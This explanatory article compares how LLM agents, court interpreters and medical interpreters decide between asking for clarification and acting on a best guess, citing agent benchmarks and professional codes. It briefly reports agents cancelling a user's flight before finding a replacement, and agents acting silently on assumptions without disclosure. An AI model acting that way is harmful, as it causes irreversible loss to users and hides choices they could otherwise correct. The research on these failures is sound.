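# When AI agents should ask clarifying questions and when they should act on a best guess

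## What it means to ask, to guess and to act on unclear instructions

An LLM agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude) that uses tools to carry out tasks such as running code, sending messages and making bookings. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which leaves things out. When an instruction is unclear, the agent can ask the user a clarifying question to find out what they meant or get a missing detail, or it can act on its best guess, the interpretation it estimates is most likely. Needless questions waste the user's attention, while acting on a wrong guess can waste work or do damage.

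Take a user who types "cancel my Thursday meeting" when the calendar shows two meetings on Thursday, a budget review at ten and a call with a supplier at three. The agent has at least five options:

- Ask which of the two the user means.
- Look for evidence. The user may have emailed the supplier that morning to say Thursday no longer works.
- Act and state the assumption: cancel the supplier call, and tell the user that this seemed to be the one they meant, so that they can correct it.
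- Act silently: cancel one of them and report that the job is done.
- Do nothing, and leave both meetings in place.

An agent can look for evidence before it does anything else, and often it should, because whether a request is clear depends on what else the agent can see. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as unclear only if its words and the available context together fail to settle which actions the user wants. By that definition, the Thursday request stops being unclear once the agent has read the email to the supplier. Acting before looking can harm the user. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agents cancelled first, found no suitable alternative, and then told the user, who now had no flight. Asking before looking can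 also go wrong. In one run of *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user, the agent asked which year was meant. All four simulated users (language models playing the user) answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The agent could have found out which years were available by checking the site before it asked.

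Acting silently is the hardest of the five to study. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which covers agents that research a topic and write a long answer, sorts their behaviour into three categories: asking, stating an assumption and going ahead, and showing no sign of having noticed a gap. An agent that saw both meetings and kept quiet falls into the same category as one that saw only the first. The user can't tell them apart either, and in both cases has no stated assumption to correct. Agents can also stop silently, and Liu and colleagues count it as a failure when an agent halts halfway without refusing or asking.

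### Ambiguous requests and underspecified requests

The Thursday request is ambiguous, meaning that its words allow two or more distinct readings. An underspecified request leaves out a detail that the agent needs to carry it out as the user wants. For example, "Book a reasonable flight", from Pu, Lee and colleagues' *LHAW* (2026), is clear enough as an instruction but gives no budget. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an ambiguous request as one that leaves unclear which problem the user means to pose, and an underspecified request as one that poses a clear problem but omits facts about the case. *QuestBench* (2025), an earlier test built on reasoning puzzles, made the same distinction.

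The distinction is unclear in practice. Pu and colleagues classify "Send the report to the team" as missing context, but in a firm with two teams, the instruction is ambiguous in the same way as the Thursday request.

Huang and colleagues also define underspecification formally, which helps in deciding how much to ask. A problem is underspecified if the known facts leave more than one possible value for its target. The degree of underspecification, k, is the smallest number of further facts guaranteed to settle the target. Suppose the target is the identity of an animal that can swim, and the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Asking whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers will always identify it, and no two of these questions will, so k is 3. If the animal is the shark, though, the question about gills is enough. An agent therefore can't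 always know in advance how many questions it will need, and has to judge after each answer whether to stop.

A question can resolve either kind of request, but the distinction matters mainly because ambiguity may be easier to notice than missing information. An agent that opens the calendar can see that two meetings match the request, but it has no similar way to see that the user left out a budget. Huang and colleagues argue that users rarely know what information the model lacks, and that a model can fill the gap with an assumed value and continue confidently, so that every later step depends on that value and the mistake surfaces only at the end, if at all. This is plausible, but their experiments cover only underspecified problems and so don't compare the two kinds.

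Spotting either kind does not by itself mean that the agent should ask. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, note that an ambiguous sentence often has one dominant reading. For example, "She's from Boston" rarely refers to Boston, Georgia. They propose that a system estimate how much clarification would improve its response, which is different from how unsure it is. Someone who asks who won the US Open might mean the men's or the women's singles. Finding out which helps a lot if the model knows both winners, but not at all if it knows neither, however unsure it is.

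### Clarifying questions and confirmations

If a user asks an agent to cancel a meeting without saying which one, the agent can ask a clarifying question, such as "Which meeting do you mean?" If it says "I'm about to cancel the supplier call, go ahead?", it has already chosen an action and is asking for confirmation. A confirmation request may happen to reveal a wrong guess if it names the meeting and the user reads it. "Proceed with cancellation?" wouldn't reveal the mistake because it doesn't name the meeting.

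Studies don't always separate questions about what the user means from requests for permission. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on underspecified tasks, counts a run as containing clarification if the agent asks for information, approval or permission. An agent that asks for confirmation before every deletion would therefore look like one that takes care to find out what the user means. How often agents appear to ask can depend heavily on whether a study counts confirmations. In *PersonaCUABench*, on tasks that called for an action, agents asked something in 78% of the runs where the user wanted to review first and in 16% of those where the user wanted the agent to get on with the task. The questions in the review-first runs were mostly confirmations.

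### The four outcomes

An agent either asks or doesn't, and the answer either would have improved the result or wouldn't. That makes four outcomes.

| | The answer would improve the result | The answer would not improve the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent asks** | Useful question: the agent was about to cancel the wrong meeting | Over-asking: the user's email had already settled it |
| **Agent doesn't ask** | Under-asking: the agent cancels the wrong meeting | Justified action: the agent cancels the right meeting and bothers nobody |

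Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, scores agents on a grid of this kind. Precision is how often the task was underspecified when the agent asked a question, so over-asking lowers it. Recall is the share of underspecified tasks on which the agent asked, so under-asking lowers it. F1 combines the two as twice their product divided by their sum. Half of Matsnev's tasks are underspecified, so an agent that asks every time gets a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of about 67%. An F1 on such a test means little until it is compared with that baseline. To avoid rewarding a fixed policy like this, Liu and colleagues pair each task with a near-identical one on which the agent should hold back, and give credit only when the agent gets both right, so always acting and always holding back both score zero.

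Matsnev's label records whether the task was underspecified, which is closely related to, but different from, whether an answer would help. Pu and colleagues test this more directly by deleting a detail from a task and running agents on it several times. If the agents always fail, the detail was critical to the outcome; if results vary from run to run, the gap is "divergent"; if the agents reliably infer what is missing and succeed, it is "benign". Asking about a benign gap is over-asking, even though the task is missing a detail.

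Matsnev's scoring also ignores what the agent asked about. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a test for data-science agents, divides needless questions into those about style preferences, those the prompt or the data already answered, and those outside the scope of the task. On ambiguous tasks, it distinguishes agents that silently picked a default from agents that asked about the wrong thing. Matsnev's scoring would count the second failure as a success, because the task was underspecified and the agent asked a question. Questions about the wrong thing may be common. Of the 609 questions that agents asked users in *PersonaCUABench*, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left unsaid, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the 53% were presumably confirmations, so they were probably not all wasted.

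### How people handle it in conversation

People often give each other unclear instructions and usually manage. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) explains this by grounding, the joint work of establishing that a listener has understood. In one recorded example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. On the paper's account, Alan hasn't managed to ask his question until that exchange is over. In the first phase of a contribution to a conversation, the speaker presents something, and in the second, the listener gives evidence of having understood it. The listener's question belongs to the second phase.

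How much evidence people need that they have understood each other depends on the purpose of the conversation. Clark and Brennan's standard is understanding "sufficient for current purposes". Gossip requires little evidence, but a telephone number has to be exact, and customers of British directory enquiries repeated the number back word for word more than 70% of the time. By the same standard, an agent would need to be surer of the user's meaning before cancelling a meeting than before drafting a note the user will read anyway.

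Clark and Brennan's other main idea is the principle of least collaborative effort, which says that people in a conversation try to minimize the total work they both do. An older view held that a speaker should find wording the listener will understand at once. Clark and Brennan argue that speakers often can't, because they are short of time or don't know what the listener knows, and that it often takes less work overall to say something rough and let the listener help fix it. By this principle, a user who says "cancel my Thursday meeting" is leaving a little of the work to the listener, as they would with a colleague, rather than being careless.

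The balance depends on the medium, though. Face to face, a question takes a second or so. By email, the other person has to notice the message, recall what it is about and write a reply. Clark and Brennan conclude that having someone else repair a misunderstanding takes a lot of effort in such media, so people put more into each message and check it before sending. They wrote long before LLM agents existed, but when an agent works in the background while the user does something else, asking a question is much more like sending an email than talking face to face.

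The best evidence on how often people ask comes from Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*. They filmed relaxed conversation among family and friends in 12 languages from 8 language families, Argentine Sign Language among them, and combed 48.5 hours of it for moments when a listener signalled trouble and the speaker then fixed it. They found 2,053, about one every 1.4 minutes. The same three forms turned up in every language, and on average they covered 92% of a language's cases:

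- an open request, such as "huh?"
- a request about one part of what the speaker said, such as "who?"
- an offered reading for the speaker to accept or reject, such as "she had a boy?"

For the Thursday meeting these would be "What do you mean?", "Which meeting?" and "The supplier call?". (Dingemanse and colleagues say that the last form asks for confirmation, but it is confirmation of a reading. In the terms used here it is still a clarifying question.)

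Listeners tended to ask the most specific question they could. The estimated chance of an open request such as "huh?" was 39% in undisturbed talk. It rose to 78% when noise had covered the words, leaving the listener little to be specific about, and fell to about 17% when one "huh?" had already failed to clear things up. Specific questions take more work to ask but leave less for the other person to do. Questions that offered an interpretation averaged 13 characters, compared with under 4 for open requests. The question and answer together were about as long as the remark that caused the trouble.

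One question every 1.4 minutes would be a bad target for an agent. Many of those repairs dealt with mishearing, which isn't a problem with typed instructions, and friends at a table are already paying attention to each other. The preference for specific questions seems more likely to apply to agents, because specific questions save the other person effort.

Davies (2006) tested rival principles about effort in conversation on coded dialogue and found the most support for the idea that speakers save their own effort, rather than for the collaborative principle that they spare each other's. A user who keeps instructions short on the understanding that the agent will ask about anything unclear should be ready to answer a question, but one who is just saving work may resent being asked to do some of it after all.

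### How an agent asks

In practice an agent asks a question by calling a tool, much as it would to read a file. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the process. The model writes its question and some possible answers into the tool call. The run pauses while the developer's program shows the question to the user, and resumes when the program returns the user's choice to the model. Each call can hold one to four questions, with two to four options each. Developers can also let the user type a different answer, and the pause can last indefinitely. Requests for permission, such as to delete a file, pause the run through the same mechanism, but Anthropic treats them as a separate case.

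*Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 2)* (Tzolov, 2026) describes a Java version that works with models from several companies. In its demonstration, a user asks which EU country to visit next, and the agent asks about interests, season and budget before suggesting Portugal, Greece and Slovenia.

The multiple-choice format pushes the agent towards the specific questions that people prefer, since it has to work out some candidate answers before it asks. Because the agent asks through a tool, its ability to ask also depends on its set-up. An agent can't ask this way if a developer restricts its tools and leaves the question tool off the list. In Anthropic's system, the helper agents that a main agent starts for part of a job don't have the tool either. Some under-asking may therefore come from the set-up rather than the model's judgement.

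Interpreters in courts and hospitals have to decide when to ask and when to carry on. They must not replace the speaker's meaning with their own, and their professional codes set out when they should stop interpreting and speak up.

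## Why court interpreters may not guess and must ask through the judge

A court interpreter restates in one language what a speaker said in another, and this version is called a rendition. California's rules of court require interpreters to do this "without embellishing, omitting, or editing". The Judicial Council of California's *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (sixth edition, 2025) gives detailed advice on unclear speech. When a speaker's words could mean two things, the interpreter should usually keep the ambiguity in the rendition, but an interpreter who can't produce a rendition without knowing more has to ask.

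### Keep the ambiguity if possible, and ask if not

The previous edition, the Judicial Council of California's *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2013), gave fuller examples. "Where did the car hit you?" could be about a place on the road or a part of the body. If the witness's language has a question with the same two meanings, the interpreter should use it. "Did you have anything to drink in the car?" could be about alcohol or any drink, and the lawyer might leave that open on purpose. If the question is unfair, the opposing lawyer can object. An interpreter can keep an ambiguity because they only have to pass words on, but an agent told to cancel a meeting has to choose which one.

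Some ambiguities can't be preserved in another language. English "you" can mean one person or several, and many languages have no word that covers both. Some languages have no neutral word for "child", so the interpreter needs to know whether the child is a boy or a girl, and perhaps whose child it is. In these cases the interpreter should ask before interpreting.

The 2025 edition's advice on the commonest difficulties comes down to this:

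| Difficulty | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|
| Words with two meanings, which the other language can keep | Keeps both meanings |
| Words with two meanings, which the other language can't keep | Asks for clarification before interpreting |
| An unfamiliar term | Checks a dictionary or asks a colleague, and never guesses |
| Something the interpreter didn't hear or understand | Asks the speaker to repeat it or the court reporter to read it back |
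| A double negative, such as "It was not abnormal" | Keeps it, and lets the judge or lawyers query it |
| A nonsensical answer, or one that doesn't address the question | Renders it as it stands |
| A speaker's mistake | Repeats the mistake |
| A term with no equivalent | Leaves it in the original language and spells it for the court reporter |

The rule against guessing applies even when a double negative makes an answer ambiguous. If a witness answers "no" to "Isn't it true that you didn't know him?", they might mean that it isn't true, or that they didn't know him. The interpreter still gives the court only the "no". The Judicial Council of California's 2013 guidance let interpreters turn "not uncommon" into "common" if the other language had no matching structure. The current edition doesn't repeat that exception.

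Two of these instructions seem to conflict, because interpreters must never interpret something they haven't completely understood, yet must render nonsense as nonsense. The sensible reading is that they must understand the words well enough to reproduce them but needn't know what the speaker meant. The 2013 edition supports this reading, since it required interpreters to reproduce an illogical answer if they could, and to tell the court if there was too little context to put it into English.

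### How an interpreter asks

An intervention is when an interpreter stops interpreting and speaks on their own behalf. In California, interpreters ask "May the interpreter request a clarification?" and never "May I". Interpreters use the first person when they speak for a witness, and the court reporter takes down only the interpreter's words, so "I" would look like the witness talking in the transcript.

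California's standard instructions require interpreters to direct all inquiries to the court "and not to the witness or counsel". The main text of the Judicial Council of California's guide also lets them address a lawyer or the court reporter directly, but not a witness. The 2013 edition recommended always going through the judge, to keep the interpreter out of the dispute between the two sides.

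The judge can then ask the witness, tell the lawyer to ask, or let the interpreter ask. An interpreter who gets permission should keep the exchange with the witness short and tell the court what both of them said. If a witness asks the interpreter, "Do I have to answer that?", the interpreter puts the question into English and lets the court answer.

Interpreters also have to correct the record as soon as they notice they have made an error. If someone else challenges a rendition, the interpreter can ask for a recess to check it, then correct it or stand by it.

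### One word with two meanings

The 2013 edition used the Spanish word "pinzas", which can mean tweezers or pliers, among other things. Suppose a lawyer in a burglary trial asks what the man was holding, and the witness answers "pinzas".

1. The interpreter considers the context. If the witness has just described the man cutting through wire, the word means pliers and there is nothing to ask. Suppose the witness hasn't said anything that settles it.
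2. The interpreter looks for a way to keep both meanings. English has no everyday word for both tools. "Tweezers or pliers" won't do, because it would sound as if the witness had hesitated between them, when in fact the witness gave one confident answer.
3. The interpreter tells the judge that the witness has used the Spanish term "pinzas", spells it for the court reporter, and says that it has several possible meanings.
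4. The judge lets the interpreter ask. The interpreter does so, then reports having asked what the witness meant and that the witness indicated pliers.

Suppose the interpreter had felt sure at the first step and said "tweezers", and the witness later mentioned a cut fence. The interpreter would have to tell the judge at the first opportunity that the earlier answer should have been "pliers". The Judicial Council of California gives a more serious example, in which an interpreter realises from later testimony that "the crack of thunder" should have been the crack of a gunshot.

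An easily translated word can also mislead. In some countries, some people use the word for "foot" to mean the whole leg. The 2013 advice was for the interpreter to say "foot" and wait, since the lawyer's next questions might clear it up. The interpreter could ask to explain only if the confusion persisted, the word was essential to the answer, and nobody else could spot the problem.

### When different codes let interpreters interrupt

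The *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary*, part of W. E. Hewitt's 1995 guide for American state courts, allows interpreters to start a communication while interpreting only if accuracy depends on it. Examples in the commentary include being unable to understand or express a word, needing a speaker to slow down or rephrase, and needing to correct their own error. With the court's permission, an interpreter may also explain "a misunderstanding that only the interpreter can clarify".

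Federal interpreters in the United States follow U.S. Courts' *Standards for Performance and Professional Responsibility for Contract Court Interpreters*, which share much of the model code's wording but are shorter and lack its commentary. The standards require interpreters to be accurate, correct their errors, stay as unobtrusive as possible and report any doubts about their own competence. They have no rule on when to ask what a speaker meant. A separate U.S. Courts manual explains how to interrupt. The interpreter first signals to the speaker to pause, with a hand gesture, a nod or eye contact. If that fails, the interpreter usually needs the judge's permission, and might say, "Your Honor, the interpreter needs to ask the witness for clarification."

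Australian courts allow interruptions more readily. Under the national standards as adapted by Queensland Courts (2025), judges should tell interpreters to alert the court, interrupting if necessary, in any of eight situations. These include not hearing accurately, being unable to interpret a question or answer for any reason, needing a dictionary and needing a concept explained. Interpreters in Queensland therefore have something close to standing permission to interrupt, instead of needing a justification each time as they would under the American model code. They still address requests for clarification to the judge, never to the lawyer or witness.

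Courts differ more sharply on whether interpreters should raise other people's misunderstandings. An interpreter in Queensland who notices a possible cross-cultural misunderstanding, or thinks the person they are interpreting for is having trouble following, should ask the judge for permission to raise it. In 2013 the Judicial Council of California told interpreters not to comment on whether a witness could understand a question, because that was for the witness or the lawyer to say. It allowed them to explain a cultural misunderstanding only once communication had broken down and people were visibly working from false assumptions.

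Courts can also decide to loosen the rules. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Working with Interpreters (GPN-INTERP)* (2023), the court may ask an interpreter to correct, clarify, qualify or explain a rendition at any time. The Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in Nevada* lets a court allow exceptions when people couldn't otherwise communicate effectively.

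### Why the rule is so strict

The first reason is that in American federal courts, according to U.S. Courts, the interpreter's English counts as the testimony, not the witness's own words. If the interpreter guesses "tweezers", the transcript will show that the witness said tweezers. Appeal judges work from that transcript and don't hear the witnesses. A challenge to an interpretation can also lead to a mistrial, so the manual tells interpreters to make sure the record contains the question, the answer, the objection and any corrected answer.

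Loiacono (2023), in *The Recommended National Standards for Working with Interpreters in Australian Courts*, cites Hayes and Hale's count of 287 Australian cases between 1991 and 2008 in which incompetent interpreting was a ground of appeal. The count includes failed appeals and incompetence of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how often guessing does harm. In 2017, a court in Western Australia overturned a manslaughter conviction because of incompetent interpreting. In another appeal, which failed, the judges accepted that the interpreting had some deficiencies but were not persuaded that these had made the trial unfair. Still, an appellant who claims a denial of procedural fairness only has to show that the errors could have changed the result.

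Impartiality is the second reason. A vague answer may suit one side in a trial, and an interpreter who gets the witness to be more specific helps the other side, whatever the motive. The *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary* aims to put people in the position they would be in without a language barrier. An English-speaking witness who rambles has no neutral official tidying up the answers, so a witness with an interpreter shouldn't have one either. Interpreters also need to appear impartial. U.S. Courts warns that jurors who speak only English can misread even a chat about the weather between an interpreter and a witness. If the interpreter asks the judge aloud in English, everyone knows what the conversation is about.

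Third, a question can change the testimony. The Judicial Council of California described an experiment on memory of a car accident. People asked about when the cars "smashed" tended to give higher estimates of the speed than people who heard a milder verb, and recalled broken glass when there had been none. An interpreter who asks "Do you mean pliers?" might likewise cause a witness to remember pliers that weren't there. The experiment didn't involve interpreters, so this is an inference, but a reasonable one. Going through the judge doesn't remove the danger, since a lawyer's question can be just as leading, but it lets the other side hear the question and object.

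There is also evidence that interpreters affect what jurors think of a witness. According to U.S. Courts, Susan Berk-Seligson's research on real and simulated court proceedings found that jurors were influenced when interpreters unconsciously altered a witness's grammar or style of speech, made testimony longer or shorter, or changed how polite, hedged or formal it was. Because these findings concern interpreters' wording, they support the ban on improving testimony more directly than the rule about asking through the judge, though they make it plausible that jurors also notice when an interpreter repeatedly interrupts.

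All this adds time to interpreted evidence, which is already slow. The Federal Court of Australia tells parties to allow two and a half hours for every hour the evidence would take in English if the interpreter waits for each short passage to finish before interpreting it. Courts evidently accept a lot of delay for the sake of accuracy. They can avoid some of the delay by letting the interpreter talk to the witness before the hearing to get used to how the witness speaks.

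### The objection that interpreting is always a matter of judgement

One objection to the rule against guessing is that interpreters constantly have to decide from context what people mean, so they seem unable to avoid breaking it. The Federal Court of Australia accepts that accurate interpreting involves "skilled and sophisticated judgments" and that a word-for-word version won't necessarily be accurate. Loiacono gives the example of tone. A way of speaking that sounds aggressive in one language may be neutral in another, and an answer that seems evasive may only be polite. In such cases, an interpreter who copied the witness's manner of speaking would misrepresent the witness. Even ordinary words need interpretation. A British witness who "put it in the boot", for example, may have meant the boot of a car.

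The rule against guessing applies when the interpreter is in doubt. The Judicial Council of California's instruction not to guess between meanings began "If there is any doubt in your mind". An interpreter who knows from context that "boot" means part of a car isn't guessing. Interpreters can also decide how to convey what a witness said, such as by choosing an English idiom to match a Spanish one, but the codes forbid them to decide what the witness ought to have said, which they would be doing if they turned a confused answer into a clear one.

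I find no threshold in the codes for how much doubt is too much.

If interpreters took "any doubt" literally, they would stop a trial every few minutes, and the 2013 edition also told them not to interfere with a vague question unless it caused "a serious linguistic roadblock". Interpreters therefore have to judge when to ask, and courts manage this mainly by choosing interpreters carefully. Queensland Courts rank interpreters by certification, with specialist legal interpreters first and uncertified people last. Loiacono, drawing on work by Sandra Hale, warns against using untrained bilinguals, who have no code of ethics to follow and may not understand the limits of the role.

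The weakness in the reply is that an interpreter who is confident but wrong has no doubt and so never asks. The interpreter who said "thunder" presumably had no idea there was anything to clarify. Courts partly reduce this risk by using interpreters in pairs for long or complex hearings. While one interprets, the other listens, looks up terms and can pass a note when something sounds wrong.

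## Why medical interpreters may step in when others misunderstand

Court interpreters interrupt mainly when they are in doubt themselves. Medical interpreters may also interrupt because they think the doctor and the patient have misunderstood each other, and in serious cases they may take the patient's side.

Medical interpreters have more freedom to step in than court interpreters because a doctor and a patient, unlike the two sides in a trial, usually want the same thing. The California Healthcare Interpreting Association (CHIA, 2017) says interpreters share the care team's interest in the patient's health, and tells interpreters who face an ethical dilemma to act in line with that interest.

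### The 2005 standards

The main American standards are in the *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), from the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC). The council held seven focus groups, wrote a draft, and asked 632 interpreters and 141 other people whether to include each standard. Large majorities backed every one. The standards therefore reflect what people in the field thought was right, not evidence that they work.

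Their starting point is close to the court rule against adding, omitting or changing anything. Interpreters generally shouldn't swap a doctor's medical term for a simpler explanation, though they may ask the doctor to put it more simply. But several standards have interpreters speak on their own behalf:

- An interpreter who doesn't know a technical term asks for an explanation before continuing.
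- An interpreter who sees a significant cultural misunderstanding alerts everyone. For example, a doctor might ask a patient who is fasting for religious reasons to take a medicine by mouth.
- An interpreter may speak out to protect someone from serious harm, such as when staff have overlooked a life-threatening allergy.
- An interpreter may act against mistreatment, such as by telling a supervisor about repeated disrespect towards patients.

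The fasting example is the furthest from asking about unclear words. The doctor's instruction is clear and the interpreter could easily translate it, but the interpreter speaks up because the patient might otherwise nod politely and not take the medicine.

### The revised standards, which are still a draft

NCIHC has been rewriting its standards and code of ethics as a single text. It has published a draft, the *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)*, and says feedback will help shape the final version. In early December 2026, NCIHC's home page had no announcement that it had adopted the revision, so the 2005 standards still appear to be in force.

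The new text relies more on judgement. NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* describes it as "not a list of rigid rules to be blindly obeyed", and NCIHC asks interpreters to choose whatever is likely to lead to the best outcome in the situation. Its *Prompts and Examples* lists questions for interpreters to ask themselves under each standard. Three of the standards cover most decisions about whether to interrupt.

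Standard 1.3 covers the interpreter's own doubts. Interpreters should ask for clarification when they meet an unfamiliar word or are unsure what a word means in context. For instance, they might ask a doctor to spell the name of a drug. They consider whether they are "fully confident" that they understood, and whether a quick clarification would help them interpret accurately. Full confidence is a demanding test, about as strict as the "any doubt" test that California used for its court interpreters.

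Standard 2.2 deals with other people's misunderstandings. Interpreters should take "thoughtful action" when a misunderstanding is probable and nobody is addressing it. Both conditions matter. A patient's puzzled face may make a misunderstanding probable, but if the doctor has seen it too and is already rephrasing, the interpreter has no reason to speak. The questions for this standard are:

- How could the misunderstanding affect the patient's care, safety or emotional comfort, or the relationship between the people involved?
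- Is this the best time to intervene?
- What action might help restore understanding?

Under the first question, the decision to step in depends on the stakes. An interpreter is clearly justified in interrupting when a patient mishears a dose, but may not be when a patient misses a nurse's joke.

Standard 2.3 limits the interpreter's role to giving the participants room to work through a misunderstanding themselves. The interpreter considers whether the difficulty is cultural or has some other cause, whether the participants are already dealing with it, and whether the listener needs background information to understand the message. If a patient describes a symptom with a word that has no English equivalent, the interpreter asks the patient to explain it and then interprets the explanation, rather than guessing at a diagnosis that seems to fit.

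The draft gives interpreters more freedom than the 2005 standards did. The duty to raise significant cultural misunderstandings now extends to any probable misunderstanding. Interpreters who notice their own errors may also consider how much the error matters and whether it is the right moment to correct it, whereas an example in the 2005 standards had them correct an important omission as soon as possible.

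The draft is stricter about advocacy, meaning action on someone's behalf that goes beyond helping people communicate. In 2005, a risk of serious harm was enough to justify it. Under draft standard 9.1, the harm must also be imminent and avoidable, and the evidence for it must be objective and verifiable. The interpreter must already have raised the problem, without success, with the person who could correct it. Interpreters should also consider whether the patient wants them to advocate.

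### "Comfort measures only"

NCIHC illustrates standard 1.3 with a family meeting about a patient's end-of-life care. The doctor says "comfort measures only" without explaining. The phrase could mean stopping treatment aimed at a cure, starting hospice care or treating only pain, so the interpreter asks which the doctor means. The example ends there, but an imagined continuation can show how the other standards would apply.

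1. The interpreter knows what each word means but can't tell which kind of care the doctor intends, and so isn't fully confident. A short question would settle it.
2. The interpreter tells the family and the doctor that the interpreter is asking for an explanation of the phrase. Suppose the doctor answers that the team will stop chemotherapy and treat the pain. The interpreter renders this in full.
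3. The patient's son asks when the chemotherapy will start again. The interpreter renders his question and waits. If the doctor explains that it won't, the interpreter has nothing to add.
4. Suppose the doctor says only "We'll keep him comfortable" and holds out a form. A misunderstanding is now probable, and nobody is addressing it. The harm could be grave, since the son might agree to something he would have refused. The best time to speak is before he signs.
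5. The interpreter tells everyone that the doctor and the son may have different ideas about whether treatment will resume, and asks the doctor to explain. The interpreter doesn't break the news to the son. Once the doctor starts to explain, the interpreter goes back to interpreting.

Advocacy would become an option only if the doctor ignored the warning and pressed for a signature.

The first interruption is more debatable than the second. An English-speaking family would have heard the same vague phrase and might have gone home without knowing what it covered. The doctor may have chosen it to be gentle. A court interpreter would usually keep the ambiguity if the other language allowed it. By asking, the medical interpreter gets this family a clearer answer than an English-speaking family would have had. That is probably good for the family, but it means the interpreter has changed the conversation.

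### Four roles, from converting messages to advocacy

CHIA sorts an interpreter's work into four roles, in order of increasing "complexity and controversy". Each role requires more skill and caution than the one before it.

| Role | What the interpreter does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Message converter | Converts everything that each person says, and asks people to slow down or take turns | Throughout |
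| Message clarifier | Points out a confusing word and asks the speaker to restate or describe it | Someone, possibly the interpreter, seems confused by a word |
| Cultural clarifier | Warns both sides of a possible misunderstanding and helps them explain their ideas to each other | Someone seems confused by a cultural difference |
| Patient advocate | Actively supports a change for the patient's sake, such as by reporting discrimination to a supervisor | The patient's health or well-being calls for it, and the interpreter has weighed the risks |

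Some trainers teach a similar scheme called "incremental intervention", in which the interpreter becomes more involved in the conversation at each step. In this model, even an interpreter who only relays what each person says in the other's language is intervening, because a third person in the room changes how a doctor and patient deal with each other.

CHIA prefers interpreters to wait for the doctor or patient to ask for help with a word, unless communication is seriously impaired. This respects people's ability to sort things out, but people ask for help when they know they are confused. If the doctor and patient each think they have understood, neither will ask, and the interpreter may be the only person who can see the problem. NCIHC's draft deals with this better because it lets an interpreter act on a probable misunderstanding without waiting for the doctor or patient to notice it.

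CHIA makes advocacy optional for interpreters, partly because it can backfire. A doctor who resents the interference may give the patient worse care, and an interpreter who acts without the patient's agreement makes a decision that belongs to the patient. CHIA therefore wants interpreters to consider what needs to change, what the options are, who could make the change, and whether the patient agrees.

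In all four roles, interpreters must tell both sides when they are speaking for themselves, a duty NCIHC calls transparency. As in court, "I" normally means the person being interpreted, so a doctor who hears "I'm worried about the side effects" will assume that the patient is worried. CHIA suggests starting with "The interpreter would like to say…". NCIHC's 2005 example is "I, the interpreter, did not understand", which California's courts would reject because it uses "I".

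Private conversations are harder to reconcile with transparency. Under NCIHC's draft, everyone should learn what an interpreter and one participant said privately. CHIA allows interpreters, in extreme circumstances, to stop the session and speak to the doctor or patient alone, for example if the patient is in danger and relatives are in the room. Telling everyone what was said could then defeat the purpose of speaking privately.

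### How often interpreters make errors

*Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (Flores, Abreu and colleagues, 2012) analysed audio recordings of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families with limited English to the two largest paediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. Professional interpreters worked on 20 visits, ad hoc interpreters such as relatives or untrained staff worked on 27, and the other 10 had no interpreter. The researchers counted 1,884 errors, about 33 per visit, and judged that 18% could have had clinical consequences. That share was 12% with professional interpreters, 22% with ad hoc interpreters and 20% with no interpreter.

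The types of error differed too. In the research review *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, "false fluency" made up 14% of professionals' errors, 32% of ad hoc interpreters' errors and 36% of errors with no interpreter. False fluency means using a word that is wrong or doesn't exist in the other language, and is probably the error type in the review closest to guessing. Omissions were common in every group, making up 42% of errors even for professionals.

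Professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, compared with 33 for those with less. Of the errors made by the better-trained group, 2% had possible clinical consequences, compared with 12% for the other group. Years of experience made no significant difference.

An earlier study led by Flores, published in 2003, found 396 errors in 13 recorded visits to a paediatric clinic. Of these errors, 63% had possible clinical consequences. One interpreter told a mother to put an oral antibiotic in her child's ears, and another told a mother not to answer personal questions. The gap between 63% and 18% suggests that such figures depend heavily on which visits researchers sample and how they judge whether an error could have had clinical consequences.

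Both studies give good reason to use trained interpreters. They are much weaker evidence on whether interpreters should step in, because neither compared those who intervene often with those who rarely do. Both also counted errors that could have caused harm but did not establish how many did.

### Willie Ramirez and Rita Quintero

In January 1980, an ambulance took 18-year-old Willie Ramirez to a hospital in South Florida in a coma. *Legal Risks of Ineffective Communication* (Van Kempen, 2007) reports that his mother and girlfriend used the Spanish word "intoxicado". Nobody in the emergency department spoke Spanish, and staff took the word to mean a drug overdose. Helen Eby, a certified medical interpreter, explains in NPR's *In The Hospital, A Bad Translation Can Destroy A Life* that the word can refer to anything a person has swallowed that made them ill, including food or a drug. Doctors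 treated Ramirez for an overdose for more than two days before they discovered that he was bleeding inside his skull, and he became quadriplegic. The case settled for about $71 million.

Working Immigrants' *An intoxicating error* (2016), which relies on research by Gail Price-Wise, gives a different account, in which the mother spoke to the doctor in English. She said that a hamburger had "intoxicated" her son and that he had taken no alcohol or drugs. One of the doctors present came from Bolivia, where people don't use the word in its Cuban sense.

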